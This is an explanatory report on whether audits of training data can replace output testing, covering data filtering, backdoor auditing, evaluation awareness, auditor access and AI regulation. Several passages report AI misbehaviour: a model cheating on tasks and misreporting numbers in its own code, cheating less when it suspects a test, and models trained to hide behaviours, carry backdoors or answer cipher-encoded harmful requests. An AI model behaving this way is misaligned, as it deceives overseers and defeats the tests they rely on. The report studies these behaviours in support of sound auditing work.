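Anthropic's experiment had a smaller effect. In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) used a classifier to remove text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The model's accuracy on questions about these weapons fell from 33.7% to 30.8%. Random guessing would score 25%, so the filter removed a third of the model's advantage over guessing, without significantly lowering its scores on harmless tests. The researchers didn't test whether fine-tuning or a helpful prompt would restore the knowledge.

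One of their results casts doubt on judging a filter without training a model. A classifier based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet was the best of six at recognising harmful documents in a test set written by language models. But when the researchers added it as a second stage after the chosen classifier, the trained model's score on weapons questions rose slightly instead of falling. They suspect that real web pages differ too much from the test documents.

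Deleting whole documents also wastes useful text. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, kept the documents but stopped the model from learning to predict selected tokens, in some versions replacing them with a blank marker. They used medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge and trained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters. They measured the effect by how much computation an unfiltered model would need to predict medical text equally badly. For the largest model, this was about 1/30 of the filtered model's computation when they filtered documents and less than 1/7,000 when they blanked out tokens. Both methods worked better on larger models.

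The filtered models scored near chance on two medical exams but often still answered health questions. One wrote that bone cysts "are a type of bacteria". A developer would want such a model to refuse, and refusal training worked well. After the same refusal training, models whose training data had blanked-out tokens declined medical questions twice as often as the unfiltered model.

Developers already filter training data for safety. Fortune's *Worried AI could teach people to build bioweapons* (2025) reports that OpenAI removed hazardous biology from the data for an open-weights model. In the same article, Stella Biderman, who worked on *Deep Ignorance*, complains that companies disclose very little about this filtering. The developers of Evo 2, a DNA model, also excluded the genomes of viruses that infect animals, plants and other complex organisms. *The Effectiveness and Durability of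 Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) cites work in which fine-tuning on the excluded genomes improved some of the model's risky abilities, though nobody knows how well an unfiltered Evo 2 would have performed.

### Filtering for behaviour

Bengio and colleagues report that filtering training data seems to work better on broad areas of knowledge than on narrow behaviours, so deleting text that describes a bad behaviour may not remove it.

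In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested whether models behave badly partly because they are trained on so much text about AI systems that do. They pretrained models of the same size as those in *Deep Ignorance*. For one, they filtered out discussion of AI and of menacing machines such as HAL 9000, replacing 9.3% of the pretraining documents. They trained two others on the ordinary data plus millions of invented documents about AI systems, which behaved badly in one model's documents and well in the other's. All the models then received the same fine-tuning and preference training. The table shows how often each model chose the misaligned option in two-choice scenarios.

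| Pretraining data | Before later training | After later training |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 35% |
| Discussion of AI filtered out | 31% | 31% |
| Ordinary plus badly behaved AI | 51% | 27% |
| Ordinary plus well-behaved AI | 9% | 13% |

Later training reduced the advantage of filtering from 14 percentage points to 4. The advantage was still about 10 points when the prompt described the models as AI assistants. But among models that had also been trained on the documents about well-behaved AI, filtering the rest of the data made very little difference by the end of training.

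The third row should worry an auditor more, because the model trained on extra stories of bad behaviour was the worst before later training but better than the filtered model afterwards. Similarly, the models trained on 4chan text became less toxic after preference training. Timing also mattered, as the final rate was 45% when the researchers added the bad stories only in the last tenth of pretraining. They trained each model only once, so some of these differences may be due to chance, and multiple-choice scenarios are a crude test of behaviour. Still, someone who knew only which documents each model was trained on would have ranked the finished models wrongly.

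### Facts that the remaining data implies

Ana's password was safe because nothing else in the data depended on it. Most facts are connected to others, so a model may be able to work out a deleted fact from what is left.

Treutlein, Choi and colleagues (2024), in *Connecting the Dots*, fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on statements of the distance between known cities and a place called "City 50337". No statement gave the place's real name. The known cities were all at least 2,000 kilometres away, and the researchers added small errors to the distances so that the model couldn't just match ones it had memorised. The fine-tuned model could then identify City 50337 as Paris and name its country and a common food there, without writing out any reasoning and with none of the distances in the prompt. In another task, models trained only on the results of individual coin flips could report whether the coin was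 biased.

An auditor who searched that data for "Paris" as the name of City 50337 would find nothing to delete, and deleting any one distance would make no difference. However, the models did not infer such facts reliably, and in a similar task they failed to learn some of the mathematical functions. The researchers also gave them about 5,000 distances for each hidden city, far more evidence than scattered hints in ordinary text would usually provide. But GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5, and current models are far more capable than either.

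The results of *Deep Ignorance* suggest that models of that size don't reconstruct much virology from the rest of the web. It is unknown whether larger models could. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) lists as open questions whether dangerous abilities can emerge in practice from harmless data that has passed a filter, and whether larger models will need stricter filtering. Rathi and Radford also acknowledge that some text improves a model's medical ability without containing medical knowledge, so filtering out medical knowledge won't remove that text.

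### When the origin of the data is the question

Some claims about a model concern its training data, such as a company's claim that it didn't train on pirated books. The right evidence for these claims is a complete provenance record, ideally with a proof of training, and checking outputs is a poor substitute.

A model's outputs can sometimes disprove a claim about what it was trained on. If a model recites three pages of an unpublished letter that nobody has put in the prompt, the letter was almost certainly in its training data. But a model may have learned from the letter even if it doesn't recite it. For example, VaultGemma's dataset contains 13 trillion tokens, yet the researchers detected no memorised passages in their tests.

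Differential privacy is designed to make it even harder to tell from a model's outputs whose data it was trained on. If ε is 2, someone who starts out 50% sure that a passage was in the data cannot become more than about 88% sure by testing the outputs, and stronger protection lowers that limit. A small ε also does not mean that people consented to the use of their data. If a hospital trained a differentially private model on patient records without permission, only its documentation of the training data could show that.

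The value of ε also needs an audit. It describes all the models that training could have produced, but an outsider can test only the one it did produce. Someone has to confirm that the code limited the size of each gradient and added the noise, and that the calculation counted repeated documents correctly.

Claims that personal data is absent are easier to check against the dataset than against the model. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes scrubbing sensitive personal information from all the pretraining data. An auditor with access could search that data for telephone numbers and count how many remain, whereas questioning the model would reveal only the memorised numbers that the auditor managed to extract.

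A licence for the training data doesn't carry over to the outputs. A company could license every book it trains on, and its model might still reproduce a paragraph from an unlicensed novel because a dozen of the licensed books quote that paragraph.

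## When can output checks stand alone, and when do they need an audit of the data?

Output checks can most clearly stand alone when the output is a formal proof. A proof checker such as Lean checks each step of a proof and rejects it if any doesn't follow. In *Prediction*, the computer scientist Martin Kleppmann (2025) points out that it doesn't matter if a language model hallucinates while writing a proof, because the checker will reject an invalid one and the model can try again. If the proof passes, the theorem is true even if the model that wrote the proof has a backdoor or a hidden preference for owls.

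### Proofs about software

Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports that Claude, in a collaboration with a company called Theorem, proved security properties of 123 open-source software libraries and found bugs that had gone unnoticed for years. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), the proofs cover 239 places where a testing tool feeds input into a library. They show that the compiled program exits normally, without a crash or memory error, on any input under 64 megabytes. Ordinary testing could try only a tiny fraction of those inputs.

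People can rely on these proofs without auditing Claude's training data, but someone still has to read what they prove. For example, a proof that a library for opening photographs never crashes would still hold if the library returned a blank picture every time. The proofs also assume a particular model of the processor and of Linux, and a program could still crash if it used a library in a way that none of the 239 entry points covers.

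The same two conditions applied when Anthropic had Claude write a formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. Lean accepted the proof, and the theorem's formal statement matched the one in Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics, so nobody had to trust Claude's wording of the theorem. In some early attempts, the agents lost track of the project and stopped working together effectively. About 7% of the final proof, excluding boilerplate, comes from those failed attempts, but that doesn't make the proof less valid.

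The checker doesn't test whether a formal statement matches what people meant. If a language model writes the statement too, a developer can have it write two versions and compare them, but both may contain the same mistake. *Validating Autoformalized Specifications via Contrapuntal Languages* (2026) measured how often this happens with formal descriptions of what short programs should do. When two descriptions in the same formal language were both wrong, they had the same wrong meaning 25% of the time on one benchmark and 10% on another. Writing the two in different formal languages lowered these figures to 22% and 6%.

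Most questions that people ask language models have no such formal statement, so developers have to rely on tests instead.

### What a run of clean tests establishes

Suppose a spam filter misfiles a share p of emails, and a tester tries it on n emails chosen at random. The chance that it gets all of them right is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the largest p that is still reasonably consistent with a perfect result, set this chance to 5%:

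(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ −ln(0.05)/n ≈ 3/n

If a filter makes no mistakes on 3,000 emails, we can be 95% confident that its error rate is below one in 1,000. A filter with a higher error rate would get a perfect result less than 5% of the time. This assumes that the test emails are a random sample of the mail the filter will handle, and that the tester recognises every mistake.

Very low failure rates take too many tests to establish. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, written by Butler and Finelli at NASA in 1993, explains this problem for computers that fly aircraft. A flight-critical component should have at most a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. By the 3/n rule, showing this would take three billion simulated flights without a failure. That is 30 billion hours of testing, or about 340 years for ten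 thousand computers running day and night.

Butler and Finelli found that reliability growth models, which engineers had hoped would save time, still require far too much testing. These models predict future failures from how quickly the failure rate falls as programmers fix bugs.

A chatbot doesn't need to be as reliable as a flight computer, but it may handle many more cases. If a chatbot gives a billion answers a day and one in a million is dangerous, it gives 1,000 dangerous answers a day. Showing that the rate is below one in a million would take three million test answers, all judged correctly and none dangerous.

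### When testers need the data to know what to test

Random tests are a poor way to look for backdoors. If a trigger appears in one in ten million ordinary prompts, 3,000 random prompts have a 0.03% chance of including it. The 3/n rule still gives a correct limit on how often the model fails in ordinary use, but the person who planted the backdoor can include the trigger in every prompt.

The training data may show a tester what to try. Egler, Schulman and Carlini (2025), in *Detecting Adversarial Fine-tuning with Auditing Agents*, measured how much this helps. They took the idea from an auditing game at Anthropic, in which a team looked for the hidden objective of a deliberately misaligned model. In their version, the auditor was Claude Sonnet 4, and it also had to decide whether anything was wrong.

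The auditor examined 13 OpenAI models that the researchers had fine-tuned. Eight had undergone known attacks, including a backdoor, number lists from a misaligned teacher, and harmful conversations written in a cipher. The other five had harmless training data. Basic content moderation of the datasets caught none of the attacks. With each set of tools, the auditor examined every model 20 times and scored its risk from 0 to 10. The table shows how many attacks the auditor detected at a threshold that gave false alarms in 1% of audits of harmless models.

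| What the auditor could use | Attacks detected | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Questions to the model before and after fine-tuning | 1.4% | 0.563 |
| A standard set of harmful requests | 19.4% | 0.761 |
| The training data | 23.1% | 0.849 |
| All three | 35.6% | 0.849 |
| All three, with requests adapted to the attack | 47.7% | 0.865 |
| The above, plus summaries of the data and the ability to run code | 56.2% | 0.811 |

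Questioning the model without seeing its training data was barely better than guessing. In the cipher attack, for example, the fine-tuned model answered harmful requests only if they were written in the cipher, which a tester would have almost no chance of inventing. An auditor with access to the data read three examples, worked out the cipher and used it to ask how to make a bomb. The original model didn't understand the question, but the fine-tuned one answered it.

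Reading the data was not enough either. When the auditor had only the data, it found the cipher, the number lists and a dataset with just 1% harmful examples much harder to catch. It did best when it could form a suspicion from the data and then test that suspicion on the model.

The percentages are rough because there were only 100 audits of harmless models for each set of tools, so a 1% false-alarm rate means one false alarm. With another combination of tools, the auditor caught 4.2% of attacks at that rate but 59.5% when the researchers allowed five false alarms. By AUROC, which uses all the scores, the training data alone was nearly as useful as the best combination. The auditor is also an old model, and a newer one might do better with any of these tools.

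An auditor may also need the training data to check whether a test is valid. A model can do well on a test because the questions and answers were in its training data, and someone who sees only its answers can't be sure whether they were. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), which compares forecasts by three AI models, repeated its main analysis without 154 of its 568 questions to check that leaked answers didn't cause the result. An auditor with access to the training data could search it for the questions.

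### Failures that the tester doesn't recognise

The 3/n rule assumes that the tester notices every failure. If the tester misses a share m of them, the limit rises to

3 / (n(1 − m))

A tester who catches every failure and finds none in 3,000 answers can conclude that the failure rate is below 0.1%. A tester who misses 90% of failures can conclude only that it is below 1%. If nobody can tell good answers from bad ones, the miss rate is unknown, so the tests can't put a limit on the failure rate.

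A reviewer who reads only a model's explanations can mistake a dishonest attempt for an honest one. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, the blogger peralice (2026) describes nearly making this mistake. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 was given tasks that could be solved by cheating, and an automated grader marked some of its solutions as cheating. After skimming those solutions, peralice thought the grader had a bug, because the model's explanations seemed honest. A closer look showed that the model had misreported the numbers in its own code by enough to matter.

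Auditing the training data wouldn't show whether a particular explanation is true. But it could give testers a reason to look more closely, for instance if the auditor found that training had rewarded code that passes its tests without solving the problem.

### Models that recognise a test

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is probably being tested. It makes test results less reliable if the model behaves differently when it does not detect a test.

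There is some evidence that models cheat less when they think they are being tested. In one of the tasks that tempted models to cheat, peralice added a sentence to the prompt saying that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. Fable 5.2 then cheated in 7% of attempts, compared with 34% without the sentence. For the earlier Fable 5.1, the rate fell only from 57% to 53%. The experiment took a couple of days, and peralice calls the findings very tentative. The 34% may understate how often Fable 5.2 cheats when it doesn't suspect a test, since it could have suspected one without being told.

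*Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports similar evidence from Anthropic's own audits. Anthropic analysed the models' internal activity and linked awareness of a test to a concrete choice in 43% of the audit transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2, which is the same underlying model as Fable 5.2 with fewer safeguards, and in 36% of those for Claude Opus 5.5. But cheema criticises Anthropic for giving little or no estimate of how the awareness changed the models' behaviour, so readers can't tell how far to adjust the test results, or even in which direction.

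What a model writes doesn't reliably show whether it suspects a test. *Evaluation Awareness*, from the AI policy think tank IAPS, cites tests in which the older Claude Opus 4.6 correctly identified evaluations 80% of the time but disclosed its awareness in only 2.3% of interactions.

Running more tests doesn't solve this problem. As n grows, 3/n becomes a tighter limit on how often the model fails in tests, which may differ from how often it fails in use. An audit of the training data avoids this problem but gives only a rough forecast of the model's behaviour, so developers also need to check outputs in real use, when the model has less reason to suspect a test. Those checks are getting harder too. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several of the properties that make AI systems monitorable were weakening in AISI's pre-release tests of models.

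### How much access an auditor should have

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell et al., 2024) argues that an outside auditor who can only query a model has too little access. A finite number of queries can reveal failures but can't rule them out without further assumptions. A developer who knows the tests can also change the model's answers to them without fixing the underlying flaw. Auditors who can see the data, the code and the developer's own test results can design better tests and trace a failure to its cause. The paper adds that a weak audit can do harm by leading regulators and the public to trust a system that deserves more scrutiny.

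They also want auditors to see the model's internal workings. For instance, an auditor may want to know whether a model tells conservatives and liberals what they want to hear. With queries alone, the auditor can only try many conversations and look for differences. If the model's activations contained no information about the user's politics, that would be stronger evidence that the user's politics don't affect its answers.

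Evaluation awareness, a model's ability to recognise when it is being tested, has strengthened the argument for deeper access since 2024. Apollo Research (2026), which tests models for deception, warns that a model that can both deceive and recognise tests may appear harmless during an evaluation and behave differently after release.

The main argument for limiting auditors' access is that secrets could leak. A rival could benefit from a company's data or methods, and criminals could misuse a stolen model. In 2021 Google went further and told European lawmakers that there would always be better ways to verify an AI system's performance than access to its source code, such as auditing its inputs and outputs. Casper and colleagues call that claim unsubstantiated. They suggest auditors could work through a restricted interface or at the developer's offices, under confidentiality rules like those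 for financial auditors. International inspectors already visit nuclear facilities under similar constraints.

An experiment gives better support for auditing with limited access. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained each of 56 models to have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattery or secret loyalty to a country, and not to admit it. An investigating agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5 then made ten guesses about each model's behaviour and succeeded if any was right. It succeeded 35.5% of the time with ordinary conversation, and 58.0% with a tool that used another model to write varied passages for the target model to continue. None of the tools for examining the target's internal activity did as well, and one lowered the success rate to 22.3%.

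So an auditor with good questions may not need the model's weights. But an ordinary chat window doesn't let users have the model continue raw text, so even this auditor needed more access than a normal user has. The best tool's success also depended heavily on how the researchers had trained the target model. It succeeded more than 80% of the time on models trained on documents describing the behaviour, but added little for those trained on examples of it, especially after the more effective training against confessing. An outside auditor who doesn't know how a model was trained can't tell which result to expect.

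Sheshadri and colleagues didn't give the agent any training data, so their results don't contradict those of Egler and colleagues. If a company will share only one thing besides query access to its model, these two studies suggest that the training data would help an auditor more than the weights. This conclusion is tentative because the studies used different models and tasks, and better tools for reading a model's internal activity could change it.

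### Combining an audit with tests

Suppose a model has a 5% chance of a certain defect, and an audit of the training data misses 40% of defective models but never rejects a sound one. Among 10,000 such models, 500 are defective. The audit passes 200 of these along with the 9,500 sound ones. A model that passes therefore has a 200/9,700, or about 2.1%, chance of being defective.

The developer then tests the models that passed the audit. If the tests miss 30% of defective models in general, and the same share of the 200 that the audit missed, 60 defective models remain and the chance that a passing model is defective falls to 0.6%. But if the tests miss all 200, the chance stays at 2.1%.

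| Tests after the audit | Defective models remaining | Chance that a passing model is defective |
|---|---|---|
| None | 200 | 2.1% |
| Miss 30%, independently of the audit | 60 | 0.6% |
| Miss 30% of the original 500, all among those the audit missed | 150 | 1.6% |
| Miss everything the audit missed | 200 | 2.1% |

The tests in the second and third rows are equally good on their own, since both would catch 350 of the original 500 defective models. A developer who knows only that the tests miss 30% of defects therefore can't tell whether the remaining risk is 0.6% or 1.6%. To find out, the developer could plant known defects in some models, as Egler and colleagues did, and see how many of the defective models that pass the audit also pass the tests.

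The assumption of independence has caused trouble in software before. To make a system more reliable, engineers sometimes have separate teams write the same program and compare the results, expecting the versions to fail independently. Butler and Finelli doubt this. If each of two versions fails once in 100,000 flights, independence would mean that they fail together once in ten billion, and nobody could run enough flights to check.

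A data audit and an output test can also both miss a defect because it is rare. If a few hundred documents are poisoned, a sample of the data will probably miss them, and a sample of ordinary prompts probably won't include their trigger. If both checks use the same list of things to look for, both will miss a behaviour that nobody has thought of.

### Using the same model for both checks

Developers often use language models both to screen training data and to grade outputs. If the same model does both jobs, the same mistake can get past both checks. For example, a model that classifies an unsafe drug dose as safe may approve a training example recommending that dose, and later approve the trained model's answer recommending it to a patient.

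*Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) measured how similar such mistakes are when small models make rough numerical estimates. The errors in two answers from the same model had a correlation of 0.906. When answers have a correlation of ρ, averaging N of them is only as good as averaging

N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

independent ones. Thirty answers from the same model are therefore worth about 1.1 independent answers, so asking it again adds almost nothing.

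Using a different model helps, but only to a limited extent, because different models' errors are still correlated. In the same study, that correlation was 0.591, which by the formula makes 30 answers equivalent to about 1.7 independent ones. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with typical values of 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters.

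It is less clear whether the second model should come from another company. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models made substantially more similar errors when they shared a developer or base architecture, but the study of numerical estimates found no clear difference in error similarity between models of the same family and other models. A more accurate model may also be a poorer second check than expected. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found that models' mistakes became more similar as they became more capable.

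These studies measured errors in answering questions, and errors in screening may be different. In the *Phantom Transfer* experiments, a language model missed nearly all the poison in the data. It could still have caught the problem by checking outputs, because the trained models' answers to the researchers' questions showed the preference that the poison taught, which was evidence the data check didn't have.

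A developer could make its checks more independent by having people review samples of both the data and the outputs. It could also split its testers into two groups and give only one the audit's findings, which can reveal a cipher or trigger that nobody would guess. The other group would base its tests on how people will use the model, so that a mistake in the audit doesn't mislead every tester.

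## What do regulators and safety standards require?

The European Union, China, Europe's aviation regulator and the US medical device regulator all ask for evidence about both the training data and the finished model. None accepts a data audit in place of testing. They differ in how precisely they define what counts as passing, and several of their rules are not yet binding.

### The European Union

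The AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence, applies its most detailed requirements to "high-risk" systems, such as those that help decide who gets a job or a university place. Article 10 requires developers to document where their data came from and how they labelled and cleaned it, and to look for biases and gaps. The data must be relevant, sufficiently representative and, "to the best extent possible", free of errors. The same rules cover test data, because testing a system on unrepresentative cases reveals little about how it will perform in use.

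Article 15 requires the finished system to reach an "appropriate" level of accuracy and robustness and maintain it in use. The law sets no number, but developers must state the accuracy and how they measured it in the instructions for use. Article 9 requires them to test the system before release against thresholds chosen in advance. Article 15 also requires protection against data poisoning where relevant, so it covers more than outputs.

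The two articles can catch different faults. The American program that chose patients for extra care by predicting their costs could have met a declared accuracy target, because it predicted costs well. But Article 10 requires developers to state what they assume the data measures. The program's developers would have had to write that they were using cost as a measure of medical need, and a reviewer could have questioned that assumption.

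Neither article applies yet. The EU postponed the original date for high-risk systems, which Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* gives as 2 August 2026, through an amendment called the Digital Omnibus. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) confirms that the amendment is in force. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the new start dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for those built into regulated products. The amendment also gives developers more freedom to use sensitive personal data, such as ethnicity, to detect and correct bias.

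Article 53 covers general-purpose models, such as the language models behind chatbots, and has applied since August 2025. Models already on the market by then have until August 2027 to comply. Developers must publish a summary of the content they used for training, mainly to help copyright holders and others enforce their rights. They must also keep technical documentation, including test results, for regulators. Most developers who release a model under an open-source licence must publish the summary but don't have to keep the documentation. This exemption is the closest any of these regimes comes to requiring information about data without requiring tests, but the summary isn't meant to show that the model is safe. Anyone who builds a high-risk system on such a model will still have to meet Article 15.

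### China's numerical thresholds

China's standard for generative AI services, GB/T 45654-2025, took effect on 1 November 2025 and sets the pass marks that the EU leaves open. An English translation is available in CSET's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2026), from a research centre at Georgetown University. The standard lists 31 risks, including incitement to overthrow the socialist system, discrimination and infringement of copyright. The main thresholds are:

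| What the provider or assessor checks | Minimum sample | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| Each source of training data | Not specified | At most 5% illegal or "unhealthy" content |
| Filtered training data, by hand | 4,000 items each for text, images, audio and video | 96% acceptable |
| Filtered training data, by software | 10% of the data of each type | 98% acceptable |
| The model's answers, by hand and again by software | 1,000 questions each time | 90% acceptable |
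| Questions the model should refuse | 300 | At least 95% refused |
| Questions the model should answer | 300 | At most 5% refused |

The data sample is random, but the test questions have to cover all 31 risks, so a model that fails 10% of the questions may fail far less often in ordinary use. The lower pass mark for answers is therefore not necessarily more lenient.

Suppose 97% of a provider's data is acceptable in a manual check and 99% in a software check, but only 88% of the model's answers are acceptable. The data would pass, but it couldn't make up for the model's failure because the assessor judges the data and the answers separately. The provider would have to improve the model, perhaps by fine-tuning it on safer examples.

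If 94% of the data and 99% of the answers are acceptable, the provider has to filter the data again even though the model did well. The 5% limit can work against safer outputs, since a forum like 4chan would probably exceed it, yet training on some of its text made the finished models of Li, Chen and colleagues less toxic. But the data rules also serve other purposes. The standard requires consent for personal information in training data, for example, and testing the answers can't show whether that consent was given.

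A model can pass both checks and still have poisoned training data or give inaccurate answers. A sample of 4,000 items would almost certainly miss 250 poisoned documents among a billion, and even if the sample included one, the data could still pass, because the pass mark is 96%. There is also no separate pass mark for accuracy. Providers must take measures to reduce errors, but gross inaccuracy is among the 31 risks only for services with higher safety requirements, such as medical information.

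These numbers also have limited legal force. A commercial catalogue entry for *GB/T 45654-2025* (2025) lists it as a recommended standard. The 5% and 90% limits are in its main text, but the sample sizes and the 96% and 98% marks are in an appendix labelled "for reference". Still, the drafters intended the standard to support the registration of AI services with the authorities, so providers have a practical reason to follow it.

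### Learning assurance in aviation

Engineers who certify ordinary aircraft software can trace each requirement to the code that implements it, but nobody can trace one to the weights of a neural network. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) therefore developed learning assurance, which asks for evidence from each stage of building a model. A 2021 NASA presentation lists the problems learning assurance was meant to solve, including how to catch errors in the learning process and how to show that datasets are correct and representative.

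The contents list of EASA's guidance follows the order of development. For a camera system that finds the runway, the main steps would look roughly like this:

1. The developer specifies what the system must do and where it will operate, for example in daylight at airports with paved runways.
2. Data management covers how the developer collects, selects and labels photographs, and whether they represent those conditions.
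3. The developer plans the training, trains the model and verifies the result, using photographs kept out of training.
4. The developer converts the model into a form that runs on the aircraft's computer, called the inference model, and verifies that version too. Conversion often rounds the weights, which can change the outputs.

The data requirements therefore help in interpreting later test results. A 99% score on photographs from sunny airports is poor evidence of how a model will perform in fog, and the records from the second step would show that foggy photographs were missing. In a 2026 paper on its approach, EASA lists data controls alongside verification, robustness testing and monitoring, and says its themes are most useful together rather than as separate checklists.

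Aviation also has the best reason to want evidence about how a system was built, because nobody can run enough flights to demonstrate a one-in-a-billion failure rate, as Butler and Finelli calculated. But good records of the data and training don't demonstrate that rate either. EASA's current proposals concern AI that assists people or works in a team with them, which is less demanding than flying the aircraft alone.

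EASA published its detailed specifications for comment on 10 November 2025 (Czech Civil Aviation Authority, *Uveřejnění EASA NPA 2025-07*, 2025). The specifications follow the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems. According to Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation*, the agency planned a second proposal for 2026 to write this general framework into the regulations for each area of aviation.

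### Medical devices in the United States

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has explicitly rejected the idea that good data is enough. In *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (2025), it warns that a model trained on representative data can still learn features that are peculiar to the dataset and unrelated to the disease. One of its examples is a ruler that appears in the photographs of diseased cases in a skin cancer dataset.

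The document is currently the fullest statement of what the FDA expects, but it is a draft, and even the final version will be a set of recommendations. Taylor (2026), in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*, reports that on 1 October 2026 the agency made finishing it a priority for the next twelve months.

A company applying to sell a device should describe where and when it collected the training data, who labelled it, how they settled disagreements, and how the patients compare with those the device is for. Developers should not have access to the test data, which should generally come from different hospitals from the training data. The FDA suggests that at least three US sites in different regions may be appropriate. It also wants results broken down by sex, age, race, hospital and equipment, because a good average can hide poor performance in one group.

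These recommendations would have helped with the pneumonia model that learned to tell hospitals apart. That model did well until researchers tested it at a third site. The FDA warns that a false clue in the training data is hard to find when the test data contains it too.

Patients and equipment change after a device is released, and the FDA accepts that testing before release may not control every risk. It encourages companies to plan how they will monitor performance, but generally doesn't require a plan for devices cleared because they are similar to one already on sale. For devices that need full approval, it can make monitoring a condition of approval. Companies must report deaths, serious injuries and malfunctions for both kinds of device.

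The FDA has already finalised its guidance on updates. According to the law firm Ballard Spahr (2025), a company can get a plan for future changes approved along with the device, then make those changes without a new application as long as it follows the plan's steps for data, training and testing. The law firm King & Spalding notes that under this guidance too, test data should be independent and generally come from several sites that supplied no training data. A company therefore can't skip testing a retrained model just because the FDA has approved the way it gathers data.

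### When the developer can't see the training data

In its 2025 draft guidance, the FDA asks companies that start from a pretrained model to specify the dataset it was trained on. A company that builds a device on someone else's closed language model usually can't do this.

In August 2026 the FDA published a discussion paper on generative AI devices that offers a partial solution. A language model's developer could voluntarily file information about the model with the agency, and device makers could refer to it with permission (Covington, *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, 2026). The device maker would still have to evaluate the finished device. Filing this information would not authorise the model for any medical use (Applied Clinical Trials, 2026).

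*Regulating a Moving Target* (Lenz, 2026) describes the evaluation the FDA has in mind, which resembles the training and licensing of doctors. Benchmark tests of medical knowledge and safety would be followed by some form of clinical confirmation, which could mean running the device on past patients' records, or alongside doctors without affecting care. If the FDA adopts this approach and few model developers file anything, approval would depend mostly on outputs. But the FDA's *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* says it is neither guidance nor a proposed policy.

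### What each regime accepts as evidence

| Regime | Evidence about data | Evidence about the model | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU, high-risk systems | Records of origin and preparation, checks for bias and representativeness | Tests before release, declared accuracy | Law, applying from December 2027 or August 2028 |
| EU, general-purpose models | Public summary of training content | Test results in technical documentation, with an exemption for most open models | Law, applying since August 2025 |
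| China, generative services | Source records, sampled content | Sampled answers and refusals | Recommended standard, in effect since November 2025 |
| EASA | Controls on collection, labelling and representativeness | Verification of the trained model and the version on the aircraft | Specifications proposed in November 2025 |
| FDA | Description of sources, labels and patients | Independent tests, usually at other sites, and monitoring | Draft guidance, non-binding |

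China's standard is the easiest to apply consistently because it gives numbers, but they mostly concern prohibited content. The FDA and EASA ask for evidence that a model does its particular job, which is closer to what patients and passengers care about. Assessing that evidence requires more judgement from the regulator.

### Objections about cost

Checking data is expensive, and some demands are impossible to meet in full. The European Commission's first draft of Article 10, in 2021, would have required datasets to be "free of errors and complete". Few large datasets could meet that standard, and legislators added the qualification "to the best extent possible". The later postponement gives companies more time to prepare but leaves people without these protections for longer.

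CSET's translators doubt that China can enforce the stricter parts of its standard, because its AI companies compete fiercely and replace their models quickly. A provider must repeat its safety assessment after every important update.

The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) warns that a badly designed framework could delay patients' access to useful tools and discourage investment. The Chamber represents companies that would pay for compliance, but delaying a device that works would still hurt patients. The FDA has asked whether it could accept more uncertainty before release in return for closer monitoring afterwards. Lenz, who advises device companies, says the agency has suggested this trade before but has been reluctant to make it.

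### Compliance without safety

A company can also meet a requirement without making its model safer. China's standard requires providers to inspect their models for backdoors. Under the reference method, however, the assessor checks only that the provider has a way of detecting them and records of having used it, so a provider whose detector doesn't work would still pass if its records were complete.

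Test scores can mislead in a similar way. The Chinese standard suggests using a bank of test questions to improve the model and then testing it again. If those questions overlap with the ones in the official assessment, the model may learn the answers without becoming safer on other questions. The FDA advises keeping test data away from developers to prevent this.

The EU requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy, which lets a developer choose a measure on which its system does well. Lenz similarly criticizes the FDA's discussion paper for not explaining how companies should set the criteria that a generative device has to meet. Two companies could run the same tests on similar devices and disagree about whether the results are good enough.
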